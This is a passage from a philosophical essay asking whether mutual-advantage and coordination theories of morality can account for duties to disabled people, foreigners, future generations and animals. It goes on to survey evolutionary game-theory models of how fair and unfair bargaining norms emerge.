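5. Therefore coordination does not fully explain morality.

Anyone who resists the conclusion has to reject a premise. Gauthier rejects the fourth, because he thinks people should trust a good theory over their moral intuitions. Other defenders reject the second. Lawrence Becker appeals to insurance, since people may protect someone because they could end up like her, while Christopher Morris and Peter Carruthers appeal to affection, since people may protect someone because they love her. Peter Vanderschraaf also rejects the second premise, in a later reply that uses a repeated game. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, reject the third because they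 think almost everyone can contribute trust, and other philosophers reject it by counting more things as contributions. T. M. Scanlon accepts the conclusion and offers a theory of only one part of morality.

### Barry, Gibbard and returning good for good

Brian Barry criticized what he called "justice as mutual advantage" in two books, *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). According to Lister's *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010), Barry's main objection was that a much stronger party can choose to dominate instead of cooperate. A rule that has to benefit both sides must then give the strong at least what they could take by force. Barry instead called rules just only if people could choose them from a standpoint that ignores bargaining power.

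Allan Gibbard replied in 1991 that Barry had overlooked a position between egoism and strict impartiality, one that Gibbard attributed to Rawls. On this view, a person can be committed on principle to treating well those who treat her well. With this commitment, the grain merchant who is about to leave the country for good would deliver because the buyer has paid her, even though she would profit more by keeping the grain. She needs no proof that honesty is in her interest. This motive describes many decent people better than Gauthier's constrained maximiser does.

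Barry answered that a person who follows Gibbard's principle is still returning like for like, even if she measures benefits from a fair starting point. Someone disabled from birth may have given her nothing to return. The principle makes people more reliable partners, but it does not extend the partnership to anyone who was outside it.

Lister tries to close this gap by separating people who will not reciprocate from people who cannot. He thinks the purpose of sharing fairly is for people to recognise one another as equals. A healthy man who lives off his neighbours and refuses to work fails to recognise them as equals, but a severely disabled woman who cannot work shows them no disrespect, so she keeps her claim to a share. This is a good explanation of why people blame the man and not the woman. But a stray dog cannot reciprocate either, and nobody infers that it should have an equal share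 of the national income. The woman's inability removes one reason for leaving her out, but Lister still needs a reason for including her, and mutual advantage does not provide one.

### Buchanan on who can contribute

In a 1990 essay that Farrelly (2004) reprinted in part in *Contemporary Political Theory*, Allen Buchanan contrasts two views of where rights come from. On the first, which he calls justice as reciprocity, only people who can contribute to the cooperative surplus have a right to any of it. The second, subject-centred justice, grounds a person's basic rights in her needs or in capacities unrelated to her power to help or harm others.

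Buchanan allows that contribution matters in some settings. If four people take out a fishing boat, perhaps only those four have a claim to the catch. A hungry stranger on the quay could still have a right to be fed from somewhere. Justice as reciprocity makes the much stronger claim that rights come only from contribution. If that held for all rights, Buchanan writes, people would violate no rights by testing bullets on noncontributors or bronzing them to make lifelike statues. Most versions also grant rights to potential contributors, because otherwise healthy children would have none.

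His second argument, which does not rely on horror at such cases, is that whether a person can contribute depends on how other people have organised the work. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to manage in a society that runs on written contracts but might be an ordinary member of a band of hunters.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people can choose between two schemes. Under a simple one, all ten take part and get 10 each. Under a complicated one, nine get 15 each, and the tenth cannot follow the rules and gets nothing. If the nine choose the complicated scheme, the tenth becomes a noncontributor, and under justice as reciprocity she has no claim on the others. The theory gives no basis for judging whether the nine treated her fairly in choosing that scheme, because it covers only what contributors within a scheme owe one another.

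A contractarian could let all ten bargain over the scheme. The nine gain 45 in total from the complicated scheme, so they could give the tenth person 10 and still come out ahead. But they have to compensate her only if they need her consent. If they can leave and set up the complicated scheme without her, her refusal won't stop them. Someone must decide before the bargaining starts whether they may do that, and that decision is already a question of justice.

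### Rawls's fully cooperating members

The people who choose the scheme behind Rawls's veil of ignorance have no reason of their own to protect the tenth person. They don't know their own talents, but Rawls assumed that they represent fully cooperating members of society. He wrote in 1980 that everyone "has sufficient intellectual powers to play a normal part in society", and that nobody has unusually expensive medical needs. His choosers therefore know that they will not turn out to be severely disabled.

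Rawls meant this as a simplification for the first stage of the theory. He held that people owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, and Buchanan reports that Rawls confirmed in conversation that people don't have to contribute to be owed justice. His defenders have proposed several ways of including severely disabled people later. Samuel Freeman would do it through a public insurance scheme once the basic principles are in place, and Jonathan Quong through the general duty to help people in distress. Cynthia Stark would drop the assumption of full cooperation when the parties design a constitution.

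Lister finds such additions ad hoc, because they seem to come from a conviction that disabled people have claims rather than from the theory's own reasoning. The order also matters in practice, because if healthy people first agree how to divide everything among themselves, whatever they later give to others will look like a deduction from what is theirs.

### Nussbaum's three groups

Martha Nussbaum developed this criticism in lectures in 2002 and in her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argues that contract theories confuse the question of who designs the principles of justice with the question of whom the principles are for. A woman with a severe intellectual disability may be unable to help design the principles, but it does not follow that they should not cover her. Appointing a trustee to bargain for her does not satisfy Nussbaum, because the trustee is also a party to the contract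 and has interests of his own to protect.

Foreigners are in a similar position if nations do the bargaining. A poor country with no army and little to sell relates to a rich one much as Little relates to Big. Some people say favouring fellow citizens is justified because citizens produce the national surplus together. Eriksson cites Robert Goodin's 1988 reply that national borders do not separate contributors from noncontributors. A foreign worker who makes parts for a country's factories adds to its surplus, while a newborn citizen adds nothing.

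Animals are Nussbaum's third group. She thinks they have claims of justice of their own, based on the kind of life characteristic of their species. On her view, the man who torments the stray dog wrongs the dog, whether or not anyone else minds.

Nussbaum replaces the contract with a list of the central things that people need to be able to do or enjoy, such as living a life of normal length, staying healthy, forming attachments and taking part in politics. A just society brings everyone up to a threshold in each of these, regardless of what they contribute. This covers the powerless directly, but it gives up the contractarian's explanation of why people would support the system. She acknowledges that her theory needs a richer account of political motivation than mutual advantage provides.

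Silvers and Francis doubt that one is available. They think capable people will resent giving up resources for nothing in return, and that her theory casts disabled people as passive recipients. They also dispute her claim that early contract theorists ignored disabled people because society shut them out. Samuel Johnson was blind in one eye, deaf in one ear and subject to spasms, and his contemporaries still treated him as a great man with some oddities. But Johnson was a celebrated writer, so his case proves little about how labourers with the same conditions lived. And taxpayers' resentment of a duty makes it harder to enforce but doesn't show that they don't have it.

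### Contracts to dominate other people

Carole Pateman and Charles Mills wrote about people whom others excluded even though their labour was extremely valuable. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Pateman argued that the supposed agreement among free individuals rested on an agreement among men that gave them power over women. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Mills argued that white people had in effect agreed to treat one another as equals and everyone else as inferior. Women and slaves were left out because their masters could take their labour without asking.

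The philosopher Ann Cudd, whom Silvers and Francis discuss, answers that contracts of this kind are irrational, because women and nonwhite people can reciprocate benefits and so everyone does better by including them. That is true only where the dominant group gains more from free cooperation than from domination. In the earlier example of two clans and a third people, each clan got 90 under slavery and 50 under freedom. Slavery may make the whole economy poorer, but a slaveholder will compare the two systems by his own income.

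Domination can also create the weak position from which a person bargains. If the law stops a wife from owning property or keeping her children when she leaves, she has a terrible disagreement point and will accept poor terms. A theorist who starts from that disagreement point will conclude that the terms benefit her.

The history that Pateman and Mills describe fits the coordination account rather well. Men, or white settlers, had to avoid fighting one another over whom they controlled, and rules about marriage and property helped them do it. The origin claim can therefore be true of these rules. The content claim is much harder to defend, because anyone who holds it has to condemn the rules without mentioning anything that the excluded people were too weak to insist on.

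### People who do not exist yet

Future people are a separate case because their difficulty is that they cannot affect the past, not that they are weak. The people of 2300 may be much richer and better armed than anyone alive today, but they can do nothing in return if people now poison their water, and no ramp, training or alliance could change this.

A contractarian can appeal to the overlap between generations. Old people need the young to look after them, and the young can make their help depend on what the old leave behind. The young will be old themselves one day, so they have a reason to treat the next generation well too. This might protect forests and pension funds, which people can inspect while those responsible are still alive, but it protects much less against delayed harms. Suppose a cheap way of burying waste saves people today 10 million pounds, and the waste leaks in 300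 years and does a billion pounds of damage. Nobody who saves the money will meet anyone who suffers from the leak. The arrangement could still work if every generation in between punished its parents for a danger that would never reach it, but self-interest gives most of them little reason to do so.

Rawls found it difficult to justify saving for later generations, even behind the veil of ignorance. His parties all belong to the same generation, though they do not know which. Nothing they choose can change what earlier generations saved, so if they care only about themselves, they will save nothing for later ones. Rawls at first assumed that they care about their immediate descendants. Later he asked them to choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. The first solution adds concern for other people and the second adds a demand for fairness between generations,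 and neither addition comes from mutual advantage.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a future person to gain. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. A woman who complains in 2300 about exhausted soil might never have existed if her ancestors had farmed differently. It is then hard to say whether their way of farming was to her advantage, because without it she would not exist to be better or worse off.

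### Scanlon on what people owe to each other

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon drops the idea that moral rules must benefit the people who follow them. On his account, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. People who reason this way want to be able to justify their conduct to one another. A stronger bargaining position is not a good reason to reject a principle, so Matthew cannot claim extra evenings for his trumpet just because he minds the din less than Luke does.

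The two clans' pact fails this test because a slave has a far stronger objection to slavery than a clan member has to doing his own work. The slaves could therefore reasonably reject any principle that allowed the pact. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so the clans cannot justify the pact by adding up small gains across many members.

Scanlon restricts this account to beings to whom it makes sense to justify oneself, meaning those that can assess reasons. He includes infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities, partly because he thinks being born to human parents is itself a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans. He thinks animals' pain gives people a reason not to hurt them, but he admits that someone who tortures an animal seems to have reason to feel guilty toward the animal itself, much as they would toward a person.

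Scanlon considers letting trustees object on animals' behalf. Carruthers, in his lecture notes *Contractualism on animals*, denies that either Scanlon's or Rawls's version of contractualism can give animals rights. He argues that people who look for rules without relying on prior moral beliefs about animals will not agree to give animals basic rights. Elsewhere he objects that appointing trustees for animals makes the theory circular, because people would do it only if they already thought animals mattered. This seems right as a criticism of trustees, and it applies equally to trustees for people who cannot reason.

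Scanlon limits his subject, so he does not have to explain every wrong by agreement and can say that tormenting a stray dog is wrong for other reasons. This amounts to saying that coordination does not explain all of morality.

### Insurance

Healthy people know that illness or an accident could leave them unable to work, so they have a selfish reason to support people this happens to. Eriksson cites Becker's *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability* (2005) for the possibility that self-interested people would set up social insurance. Sugden, who defends markets on the grounds of mutual benefit, argues that a market economy can benefit citizens in general only if social insurance partly compensates them for bad luck.

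Suppose 100 people start life able to work, and five of them will later become permanently disabled, though nobody knows which five. Another five people are disabled from birth. Anyone who works produces 100, and each person's utility is the square root of what he receives.

| Arrangement | What a person born able to work can expect | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 100 with a 95% chance, otherwise nothing | 9.50 |
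| Insurance for the 100 born able to work | 95 for certain | 9.75 |
| Insurance for all 105 | about 90 for certain | 9.51 |

Insuring everyone is slightly better for the 100 than having no insurance, so it is mutually advantageous. But they do even better by leaving out the five who were disabled from birth. If there were six such people, insuring everyone would be worse for the 100 than having no insurance.

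People who plan to have children might insure them before birth, but the child's protection would depend on the parents' concern. A theorist could also ask what insurance people would buy if they did not know whether they had been born disabled. This insurance would cover everybody, but adults do know, and only a commitment to impartiality would make them reason as if they didn't. Insurance also does nothing for animals, because people run no risk of becoming animals.

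### Trust

Silvers and Francis picture a social contract as the gradual growth of trust, and they think the critics go wrong by picturing it as a bargaining session. Trust can develop between people of very different abilities. A baby can trust its parents without being able to negotiate, and so can many adults with severe intellectual disabilities.

Their best argument is that how people treat someone who cannot reward or punish them is good evidence of whether they keep their commitments. If a town's merchants look after a disabled neighbour, a stranger has more reason to pay them in advance for grain. Bad treatment can likewise reduce trust. Jacobus tenBroek, who founded the National Federation of the Blind in the United States, condemned the low-paid workshops where blind people made brooms, partly because they eroded trust in the country's professed commitment to democratic principles.

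In *The Capacity to Trust as a Contractual Basis for Robust Moral Status*, Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry calls this the best contractarian argument for including people with severe intellectual disabilities. Eriksson doubts that the extra trust would be worth the burden on the people who provide it. She notes that able-bodied people can be trusting too, and that disabled people vary in how trusting they are. The history of slavery is another reason for doubt. Slaveholders lent one another money and honoured their debts although everyone could see how they treated their slaves. Evidently, people can think "he would never do that to one of us", and cruelty to outsiders then reduces their trust very little.

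Silvers and Francis accept that people in deep comas presumably cannot trust anyone. Among animals, they think people owe trustworthiness only to those, such as pets, that people have put in a position to trust them. A stray dog that has learned to run from people does not obviously qualify. They add that a man who whips his fallen carthorse looks like a bad person to do business with, but that objection is more about his customers' safety than about the horse.

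### Affection

Parents who bargain will insist on protecting their children, and dog owners will insist on protecting their dogs. Morris and others use this to give the powerless secondary moral standing, which is standing someone has because a party to the agreement cares about them. This probably explains much of actual law. But Eriksson points out that a severely disabled child may outlive her parents, and some people never find anyone else who loves them. They may then lack even secondary standing, as may a stray dog, which has no owner to bargain for it.

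Even when affection protects someone, it may be the wrong reason for protecting them. If a man who kills a disabled child has broken only an agreement with her parents, he seems to have wronged them and not her. Van Schoelandt notes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* that some critics will object for this reason even if the vulnerable get everything they need. Beaudry similarly complains in *Disability and Contractual Expectations* that contract theories tend to make the status of severely disabled people derivative or contingent.

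Carruthers wanted to avoid this result for humans. In *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, Boonin-Vail quotes his claim that contractualism gives "full moral standing to all human beings" while withholding it from animals on non-arbitrary grounds. One of Carruthers's reasons is that no sharp line separates rational adults from infants and senile people, so a rule that tried to draw one would invite abuse. This gives rational agents a good reason to protect all humans, but the reason is the danger to rational agents, which would shrink if a reliable test could identify the people who will never reason.

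Carruthers explains why mistreating animals is wrong by appealing to character as well as to their owners' feelings. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for good with a cat and, out of boredom, starts using it as a dartboard. No one else will ever know or mind. Carruthers says she acts wrongly because she shows cruelty, a trait that rational agents have reason to condemn because of how cruel people treat one another. But Astrid will never meet another person. Many farmers have also handled animals roughly and treated their neighbours well, which suggests that people can be cruel to animals without being cruel to each other. If cruelty to animals never went with cruelty to people, Carruthers would have no objection left to what Astrid does, although the cat would suffer just as much.

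### Counting more things as contributions

Some philosophers reply that critics take too narrow a view of what people contribute. Stephen Hawking was severely disabled and made great contributions to physics. People who cannot hold a job may give love and companionship to those who can. Eriksson agrees that such examples correct a common prejudice, but she thinks they bring more people into the bargain and still leave some out. It is also precarious to depend on making someone else feel loved. A disabled woman could lose her food if she failed to be affectionate, while her carer could abuse her without losing anything.

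A still wider definition of contribution includes obeying the law or leaving other people in peace. Almost anyone can do that, including someone who cannot move. But if a man could not harm others even if he tried, they gain nothing from his restraint. Others may leave him in peace in return, as Eriksson notes, but that does not feed him. If the definition is wide enough to include him, others no longer have a selfish reason to share with people just because they count as contributors.

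### Whether intuition should yield to theory

Each of these replies leaves someone out, so anyone who wants coordination to explain all of morality eventually needs Gauthier's answer that intuitions should give way to theory. That answer is stronger than his critics usually allow, because intuitions about who matters have often been wrong. Many slaveholders felt certain that slavery was natural, and a theory that had to agree with everyone's convictions could never have corrected them. Sympathy also depends on appearance, so people feel more for a puppy than for a rat, though both can suffer.

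The slaveholders' mistake was to ignore the suffering of people in their power, and they would have been just as mistaken if the slaves had had no hope of resisting. But under Gauthier's theory, slaveholders are mistaken only where slaves have something to bargain with.

One reason to believe Gauthier's theory is that it explains why people should keep promises and deal honestly. But people know these are duties largely through the kind of intuition he tells them to distrust. If such intuitions support the theory when they agree with it, they should also count against it when they don't. Gauthier could instead rest the theory on rationality alone and claim only to show what self-interested people have reason to do. Intuitions about dogs or disabled children could not refute him then, but he would have given up the claim that morality requires nothing more.

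Buchanan's argument about the two schemes stands either way, because it does not rely on an intuition about the powerless. The tenth person could contribute until the other nine changed the rules, and she can ask whether they were entitled to do so without her.

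## How fair and unfair rules evolve: models from 1984 to 2026

Gauthier's bargainers work out fair terms and then decide whether to keep them, but few people have ever adopted a moral rule that way. Since the 1980s, many theorists have instead studied how a rule could spread without anyone choosing it for the group. People repeat what has worked for them and copy others who are doing well. Natural selection has a similar effect, since behaviour that leads to more descendants becomes more common. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) finds the same approach in Hume and Rousseau, who thought societies work out such rules slowly. Such a process can settle only at an equilibrium, because anywhere else some other behaviour would do better and spread.

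### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this approach famous with two computer tournaments, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). People submitted programs that played the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times and could remember earlier moves. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 62. The winner both times was tit-for-tat, a simple program that cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's last move. It can never score more than the partner it is playing, but it sustained cooperation with so many others that it had the highest total.

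Take the trade game from the first section, with payoffs of 2 each for honesty, 1 each for cheating, and 3 and 0 when only one side cheats. If there is always a nine in ten chance of another deal, each pair of traders makes ten deals on average, and a trader can expect these totals:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trader plays tit-for-tat | 20 | 9 |
| Trader always cheats | 12 | 10 |

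Tit-for-tat does better than cheating if more than one partner in nine also plays it. A lone tit-for-tat player among cheats does slightly worse than they do, but a small group of such players who mostly deal with one another will prosper and attract imitators.

In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) complains that the fuss about tit-for-tat distracted people from a harder problem. Repeated games have a huge number of cooperative equilibria, and the tit-for-tat tournaments do not explain why a society would settle on one rather than another.

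### The folk theorem

Several game theorists discovered this abundance of equilibria independently in the early 1950s, and their result became known as the folk theorem. It relies on each player's minimax payoff, which is the most she can get when the others try to keep her payoff as low as possible. If the players are patient, expect to go on meeting and can see what the others do, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than her minimax payoff can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Everyone plays their part in that outcome because if anyone deviates, the others hold her to her minimax payoff from then on.

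In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) gives the example of diamond traders in Antwerp, who hand over stones for inspection without a written contract because the market excludes anyone suspected of cheating. Punishments among friends are usually much milder, such as a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away.

Two traders in the trade game can sustain honest dealing because it gives them 2 each, more than the 1 that either can always secure by cheating. They can also sustain an arrangement in which A cheats B in four deals out of ten while B always stays honest. A then averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. B accepts this because A would otherwise cheat him every time, leaving him with 1 at best.

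Suppose A can also raid B's farm, which leaves B with −5 whatever he does, and B can work A's land for nothing, which gives A 4 and B −4. B's minimax payoff falls to −5, so the theorem allows an equilibrium in which he works for nothing every day. The theorem guarantees a player only what the others cannot take from him, which is almost nothing if they can starve or beat him whenever they like.

The theorem also allows B to be treated better. Suppose A trades with a third farmer, C, and each would stop trading with the other for mistreating B. If their trade is valuable enough, they will both leave B alone, even if B can do nothing for either of them. But it could equally be an equilibrium for A and C to shun anyone who treats B well. Self-interest can sustain either rule, so the theorem cannot explain why people would protect B instead of persecuting him.

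### Dividing a cake

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms tries to explain why equal division is so common. He imagines two people dividing a chocolate cake to which neither has any special claim. Each demands a share. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. Equal shares are an equilibrium, but so are splits of 60–40 and 90–10.

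O'Connor gives a simplified version with a cake of size 10 and demands of 3, 5 or 7, which she labels Low, Medium and High. Let *l* be the share of the population who demand Low and *h* the share who demand High. If people meet at random, their average payoffs are:

- Low: 3
- Medium: 5(1 − *h*)
- High: 7*l*

Skyrms used the replicator dynamics, a rule that makes a demand more common when it earns more than the population average and less common when it earns less. If a third of people start with each demand, Low earns 3, Medium earns 3.3 and High earns 2.3. Medium grows fastest, and eventually everyone asks for half. But if 40 per cent start with Low, 10 per cent with Medium and 50 per cent with High, Medium earns only 2.5 and dies out. The population settles at three Lows for every four Highs, with everyone averaging 3. O'Connor calls this outcome "fractious". Two Highs who meet get nothing,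 while two Lows leave some of the cake uneaten.

Medium has an advantage because it is the only demand that divides the cake exactly when both people choose it. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, a population that starts from a random mixture reaches fair division about 62 per cent of the time. Fair division is therefore the most likely outcome, but it fails to evolve in about 38 per cent of cases.

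Equality does better if people tend to meet others who make the same demand. Suppose each person meets her own kind with probability *c* and otherwise meets someone at random. In the fractious population, someone who starts asking for half averages 5*c* + 15/7, while everyone else still averages 3. Once *c* is above about 17 per cent, she does better, so her demand spreads and eventually takes over.

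Geography could have this effect. In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), Skyrms and Jason Alexander studied people who bargain with those living near them. A small cluster of people who ask for half can do well because they mostly deal with each other, and people at its edge can see this and copy them. But Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny had objected in 1998 that someone who demands two thirds also has reason to be choosy and will look for people who accept one third. If the two find each other easily, they waste no cake, and equality loses much of its advantage.

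### Binmore on fairness and power

Binmore thinks people's sense of fairness evolved as a way to choose among the equilibria that the folk theorem allows. He traces it to food-sharing. Vampire bats die if they don't feed for several nights, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate that has helped it before. Early human foragers faced a similar risk. Two people who agree to share food don't know which of them will be lucky tomorrow, so each has to consider both positions. Binmore suggests that people later learned to imagine themselves in someone else's position as well as in their own possible future. Rawls's original position would then formalize a habit people already had.

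The habit leads to what Binmore calls the egalitarian solution. Let *x* be what each person gets, *s* what each has without an agreement, and *w* a "social index" that their culture assigns to each of them. The fair division is the one at which

(*x*A − *s*A)/*w*A = (*x*B − *s*B)/*w*B

In the earlier case, A and B can divide 100 pounds, but A gets 40 and B loses 20 if they fail to agree. If their indices are equal, each gains 40, so A ends up with 80 and B with 20. If custom gives B an index three times as large as A's, A gains 20 and B gains 60, which leaves A with 60 and B with 40. However, Binmore expects culture to adjust the indices until the fair division matches Nash's bargaining solution. That solution gives A 80 and B 20, so a custom that favours B would not last. Fairness could still override bargaining power when a new problem arises, but only until the indices adjust.

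Binmore accepts this consequence. He describes fairness as "a means of balancing power rather than as a substitute for power". His main evidence for an inherited sense of fairness is that pure hunter-gatherer societies have no bosses and share food, especially meat, very equally. But he also says infanticide is common in these societies, so a society can evidently share equally among adults without protecting babies.

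Family members may care about one another without any bargain, because they share genes. Binmore thinks rules sometimes spread from families to strangers when people mistakenly treat an outsider as a relative. Such a mistake normally dies out unless it produces an equilibrium among the wider group. It seems to follow that kindness to someone who can never repay it will tend to disappear unless others reward it.

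Binmore asks what good it would have done to campaign against slavery in the ancient world, where even Aristotle considered barbarians slaves by nature. He advises reformers to work out which other equilibria their society could reach and which levers of power they can use. This may be good tactical advice, but an Athenian slave could have agreed that nobody would listen to him and still believed that his owner was wronging him. Binmore says that nobody, himself included, has any moral authority, only aspirations for society, so on his view the slave's belief has no more authority than his owner's.

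Sugden doubts that the original position explains even everyday fairness. His example is the rule that when two drivers meet at a crossroads, the first to arrive goes first. As with keeping left, each driver follows the rule because he expects the other to, and resents anyone who breaks it. Neither has to imagine bargaining without knowing which driver he will be. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and apply. Binmore agrees that most norms develop gradually, but replies that fairness norms have a structure that other conventions lack. Sugden's explanation seems better for traffic, though Binmore's theory is more useful when people disagree about how much each of them deserves.

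### How classes can emerge from nothing

Everyone in Skyrms's population looks alike. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) asked what happens if agents can see which of two groups a partner belongs to. Their simulated agents are either light or dark, and colour doesn't affect what they can do. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. It remembers what its recent partners from each group demanded and usually makes the demand that would have won it the most against them, but occasionally it chooses at random.

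Suppose that of the last 20 dark agents a light agent met, nine demanded 70 and 11 demanded 50. She can expect 27.5 if she asks for half and 30 if she asks for 30, so she asks for 30. Dark agents who meet her learn that light agents ask for less, so they demand 70 more often, which gives other light agents more reason to ask for 30.

After 225 periods of one run with 50 agents of each colour, agents shared equally within their own group, but dark agents took 70 whenever they met light ones. In another run, dark agents also dominated light ones, and the light agents quarrelled with each other over every pie. These patterns arose because early accidents created expectations, and it was in each agent's interest to act on them. No agent in either run had started out with a prejudice or conquered another.

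Axtell and colleagues prove that society spends most of its time at equality in the very long run if agents have long memories, the population is much larger than the number of meetings each agent remembers, and random choices are rare. But reaching equality may take longer than any society lasts. Even with only ten agents who all look alike and remember 18 meetings, moving from the fractious state to equality takes about a million periods on average. Class systems lasted so much longer that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure the time needed to escape them. O'Connor reports that several later models support the general result, including Poza's (2011) replication in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*.

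### Group size and power

In a 2017 model, the philosopher Justin Bruner found that small groups can end up at a disadvantage merely because they learn faster. Suppose a town has 90 yellow people and ten green people, who meet at random. A green person deals with yellows about nine times in ten, while a yellow person deals with greens about one time in ten, so the greens adapt to the yellows much faster than the yellows adapt to them. If modest demands are the safest at first, the greens will soon be making them, and the yellows can then gradually learn to demand more. The small group can instead gain an advantage if bold demands do better at first, because it learns to make them sooner.

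O'Connor thinks the effect will more often worsen existing inequalities, because poor people cannot afford to risk a failed bargain. She cites a 2021 experiment by Mohseni and colleagues in which smaller groups tended to get worse terms.

Power has a more direct effect. In a 2018 model by Bruner and O'Connor, one group has a better disagreement point than the other. Suppose that in the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, members of the strong group still get 2 when a bargain fails, while members of the weak group get nothing. A weak person then does better by asking for 3 than for 5 once more than 40 per cent of her partners demand 7, while for a strong person the threshold is two thirds. The strong therefore have less reason to lower their demands and do so more slowly, so the weak usually learn to accept less first, though early accidents can still favour the weak.

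A few powerful people can give their whole group an advantage. O'Connor describes a model in which only some men use violence to get their way at home. Women who learn to yield to those men also yield to other men, so peaceful men benefit too. An advantage can also grow, because a group that gets more now has more to fall back on later.

If light agents could easily pass as dark ones, they would do so to escape the bad terms. Models by Liam Kofi Bright and colleagues (2022) suggest that powerful groups will therefore learn to discriminate by traits that are easy to see and hard to change, which may help explain why race has played such a large part in oppression. O'Connor argues that someone who gets bad terms cannot improve them by asking for more alone, and that teaching people to be fair does not change what they gain by giving way. She concludes that reformers are more likely to succeed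 by redistributing wealth or getting many people to refuse bad terms together.

Even the weak group in these models has some bargaining power, because the strong also lose if its members refuse a deal. If the strong got 7 or more when a bargain failed, none of the three demands would get them more than that, so they would have no reason to bargain. O'Connor acknowledges that her models do not capture the history behind Mills's racial contract.

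### Reputation and people who cannot help

In all these models, people respond to how others have treated them or to a partner's group. People can also respond to how a partner has treated others. In Sugden's 1986 mutual aid game, for example, people help those in good standing. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (October 2026), Peña, Garcia and Handfield examined every system of this kind up to a certain complexity.

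In their model, people meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. An observer then judges each of them good or bad, and the whole population accepts that verdict as the person's standing. A strategy specifies whether a person cooperates or defects for each combination of her own standing and her partner's. There are four combinations, so 2⁴, or 16, strategies are possible. A norm specifies how the observer judges someone, given both people's standing and both people's actions. That makes 16 combinations and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible norms. Pairing each strategy with each norm gives 1,048,576 moral systems.

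The study measured how often people cooperate under each system and how well its strategy resists invasion by other strategies. It covered three kinds of game: prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games, where cooperating is the better choice if the other person will not, and stag hunts, where the best choice is to do whatever the other person does. With small error rates, 1,024 systems stood out as both cooperative and very stable. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with others in good standing and refuse to cooperate with those in bad standing. The norm is also consistent, meaning that when a partner follows the strategy, the observer approves of exactly those people who follow it too. An inconsistent norm gives a good reputation to some people who follow a different strategy, and they can then exploit everyone else's cooperation.

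When errors are extremely rare, only 256 systems are stable in every game studied. Under these systems, a person in bad standing regains good standing by cooperating with everybody. The norm must also condemn a person in good standing who cooperates with a bad partner. Otherwise, people who help everyone could spread, which would undermine the system in some games.

Another 256 of the 1,024 systems resemble a culture of honour, in which a person who has lost her good reputation regains it by refusing to cooperate with anyone. Peña and colleagues found that these systems are stable in all the snowdrift games and stag hunts but not in all the prisoner's dilemmas. So when people judge others by the standard they follow themselves, this can stabilise a society that admires retaliation as well as one that admires making amends.

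The model assumes that everyone has the same payoffs, the same ability to help, and the same small chance of failing to help when they mean to, perhaps because they lack the energy. Nobody is permanently unable to help. By the rules of the simplest of the 256 most stable systems, such a person would become bad when she failed to help someone in good standing. To recover, she would have to help somebody, which she cannot do. People in good standing would refuse to help her without losing their standing, and would lose it if they helped. Except on the rare occasions when an observer called her good by mistake, only bad people trying to regain their good standing would help her.

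Some of the other 255 norms could excuse a person who helped her, but people in good standing who followed the strategy would still refuse. The norms depend on standing and conduct but not ability, so they treat someone who cannot help the same as someone who will not. A norm that included ability might protect her, but it would also have to deal with people who pretend to be unable.

### Whether stability can show that a rule is just

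The models make the origin claim more plausible because they show how rules could arise and last without a sovereign, a meeting or any concern for others. They don't show that rules did arise this way, and historians would have to determine whether a particular society became unequal through accidents of learning or through conquest. The models can explain unfair rules as well as fair ones, which counts in their favour because real societies have had plenty of both.

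For the same reason, they cannot support the content claim by themselves. An equal split and a 70–30 split between groups are both equilibria, and neither wastes any of the cake. The equal split arises more often in some models, but this depends on details such as group size. If a town's minority shrank and bad terms for it became more likely, nobody would conclude that those terms had become fairer. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms do not try to derive the idea of fairness from the dynamics. They call the equal split fair because people already judge it so, and say that little depends on the label.

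A defender of the coordination view could reply that the just rules are those that would evolve among people who have equal power and cannot see one another's group. Those rules would usually favour equal division. But this standard requires people to ignore their actual differences, as Rawls's veil of ignorance does, and the stronger side has no self-interested reason to do that.

An outcome can also be unfair even if everyone acted freely. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that a distribution of wealth is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps. O'Connor points out that the bargaining models arguably meet this condition, since nobody forces anyone to accept a deal, yet one group can end up with far less because of a meaningless tag.

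In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, Barry suggests a better use for theories of this kind. He thinks Hume's account of the conditions for justice, such as rough equality of power, is impressive if read as explaining when moral rules will actually restrain people. Read that way, it explains why victorious armies enslaved the defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples, and why humans have treated other animals so badly. In each case the victims were too weak to make restraint worthwhile for the stronger side. Barry can accept that explanation and still condemn what the stronger side did, but his reason for condemning it has to come from outside Hume's account.

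## Whether facts about cooperation can make moral claims true, 1986 to today

Barry thought Hume's theory explains why the strong often fail to restrain themselves, but that the reason for condemning them must come from somewhere else. Some philosophers think facts about cooperation can provide that reason too. They hold that these facts make it true that slavery or cheating is wrong, which is the truth claim from the first section. To judge this claim, we need to know which facts about cooperation they can appeal to.

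### What the facts settle

Suppose two farmers, A and B, share a stream. A lives upstream and can shut off B's water, while B maintains the channel they both use. The invented figures below show what each harvests in a season.

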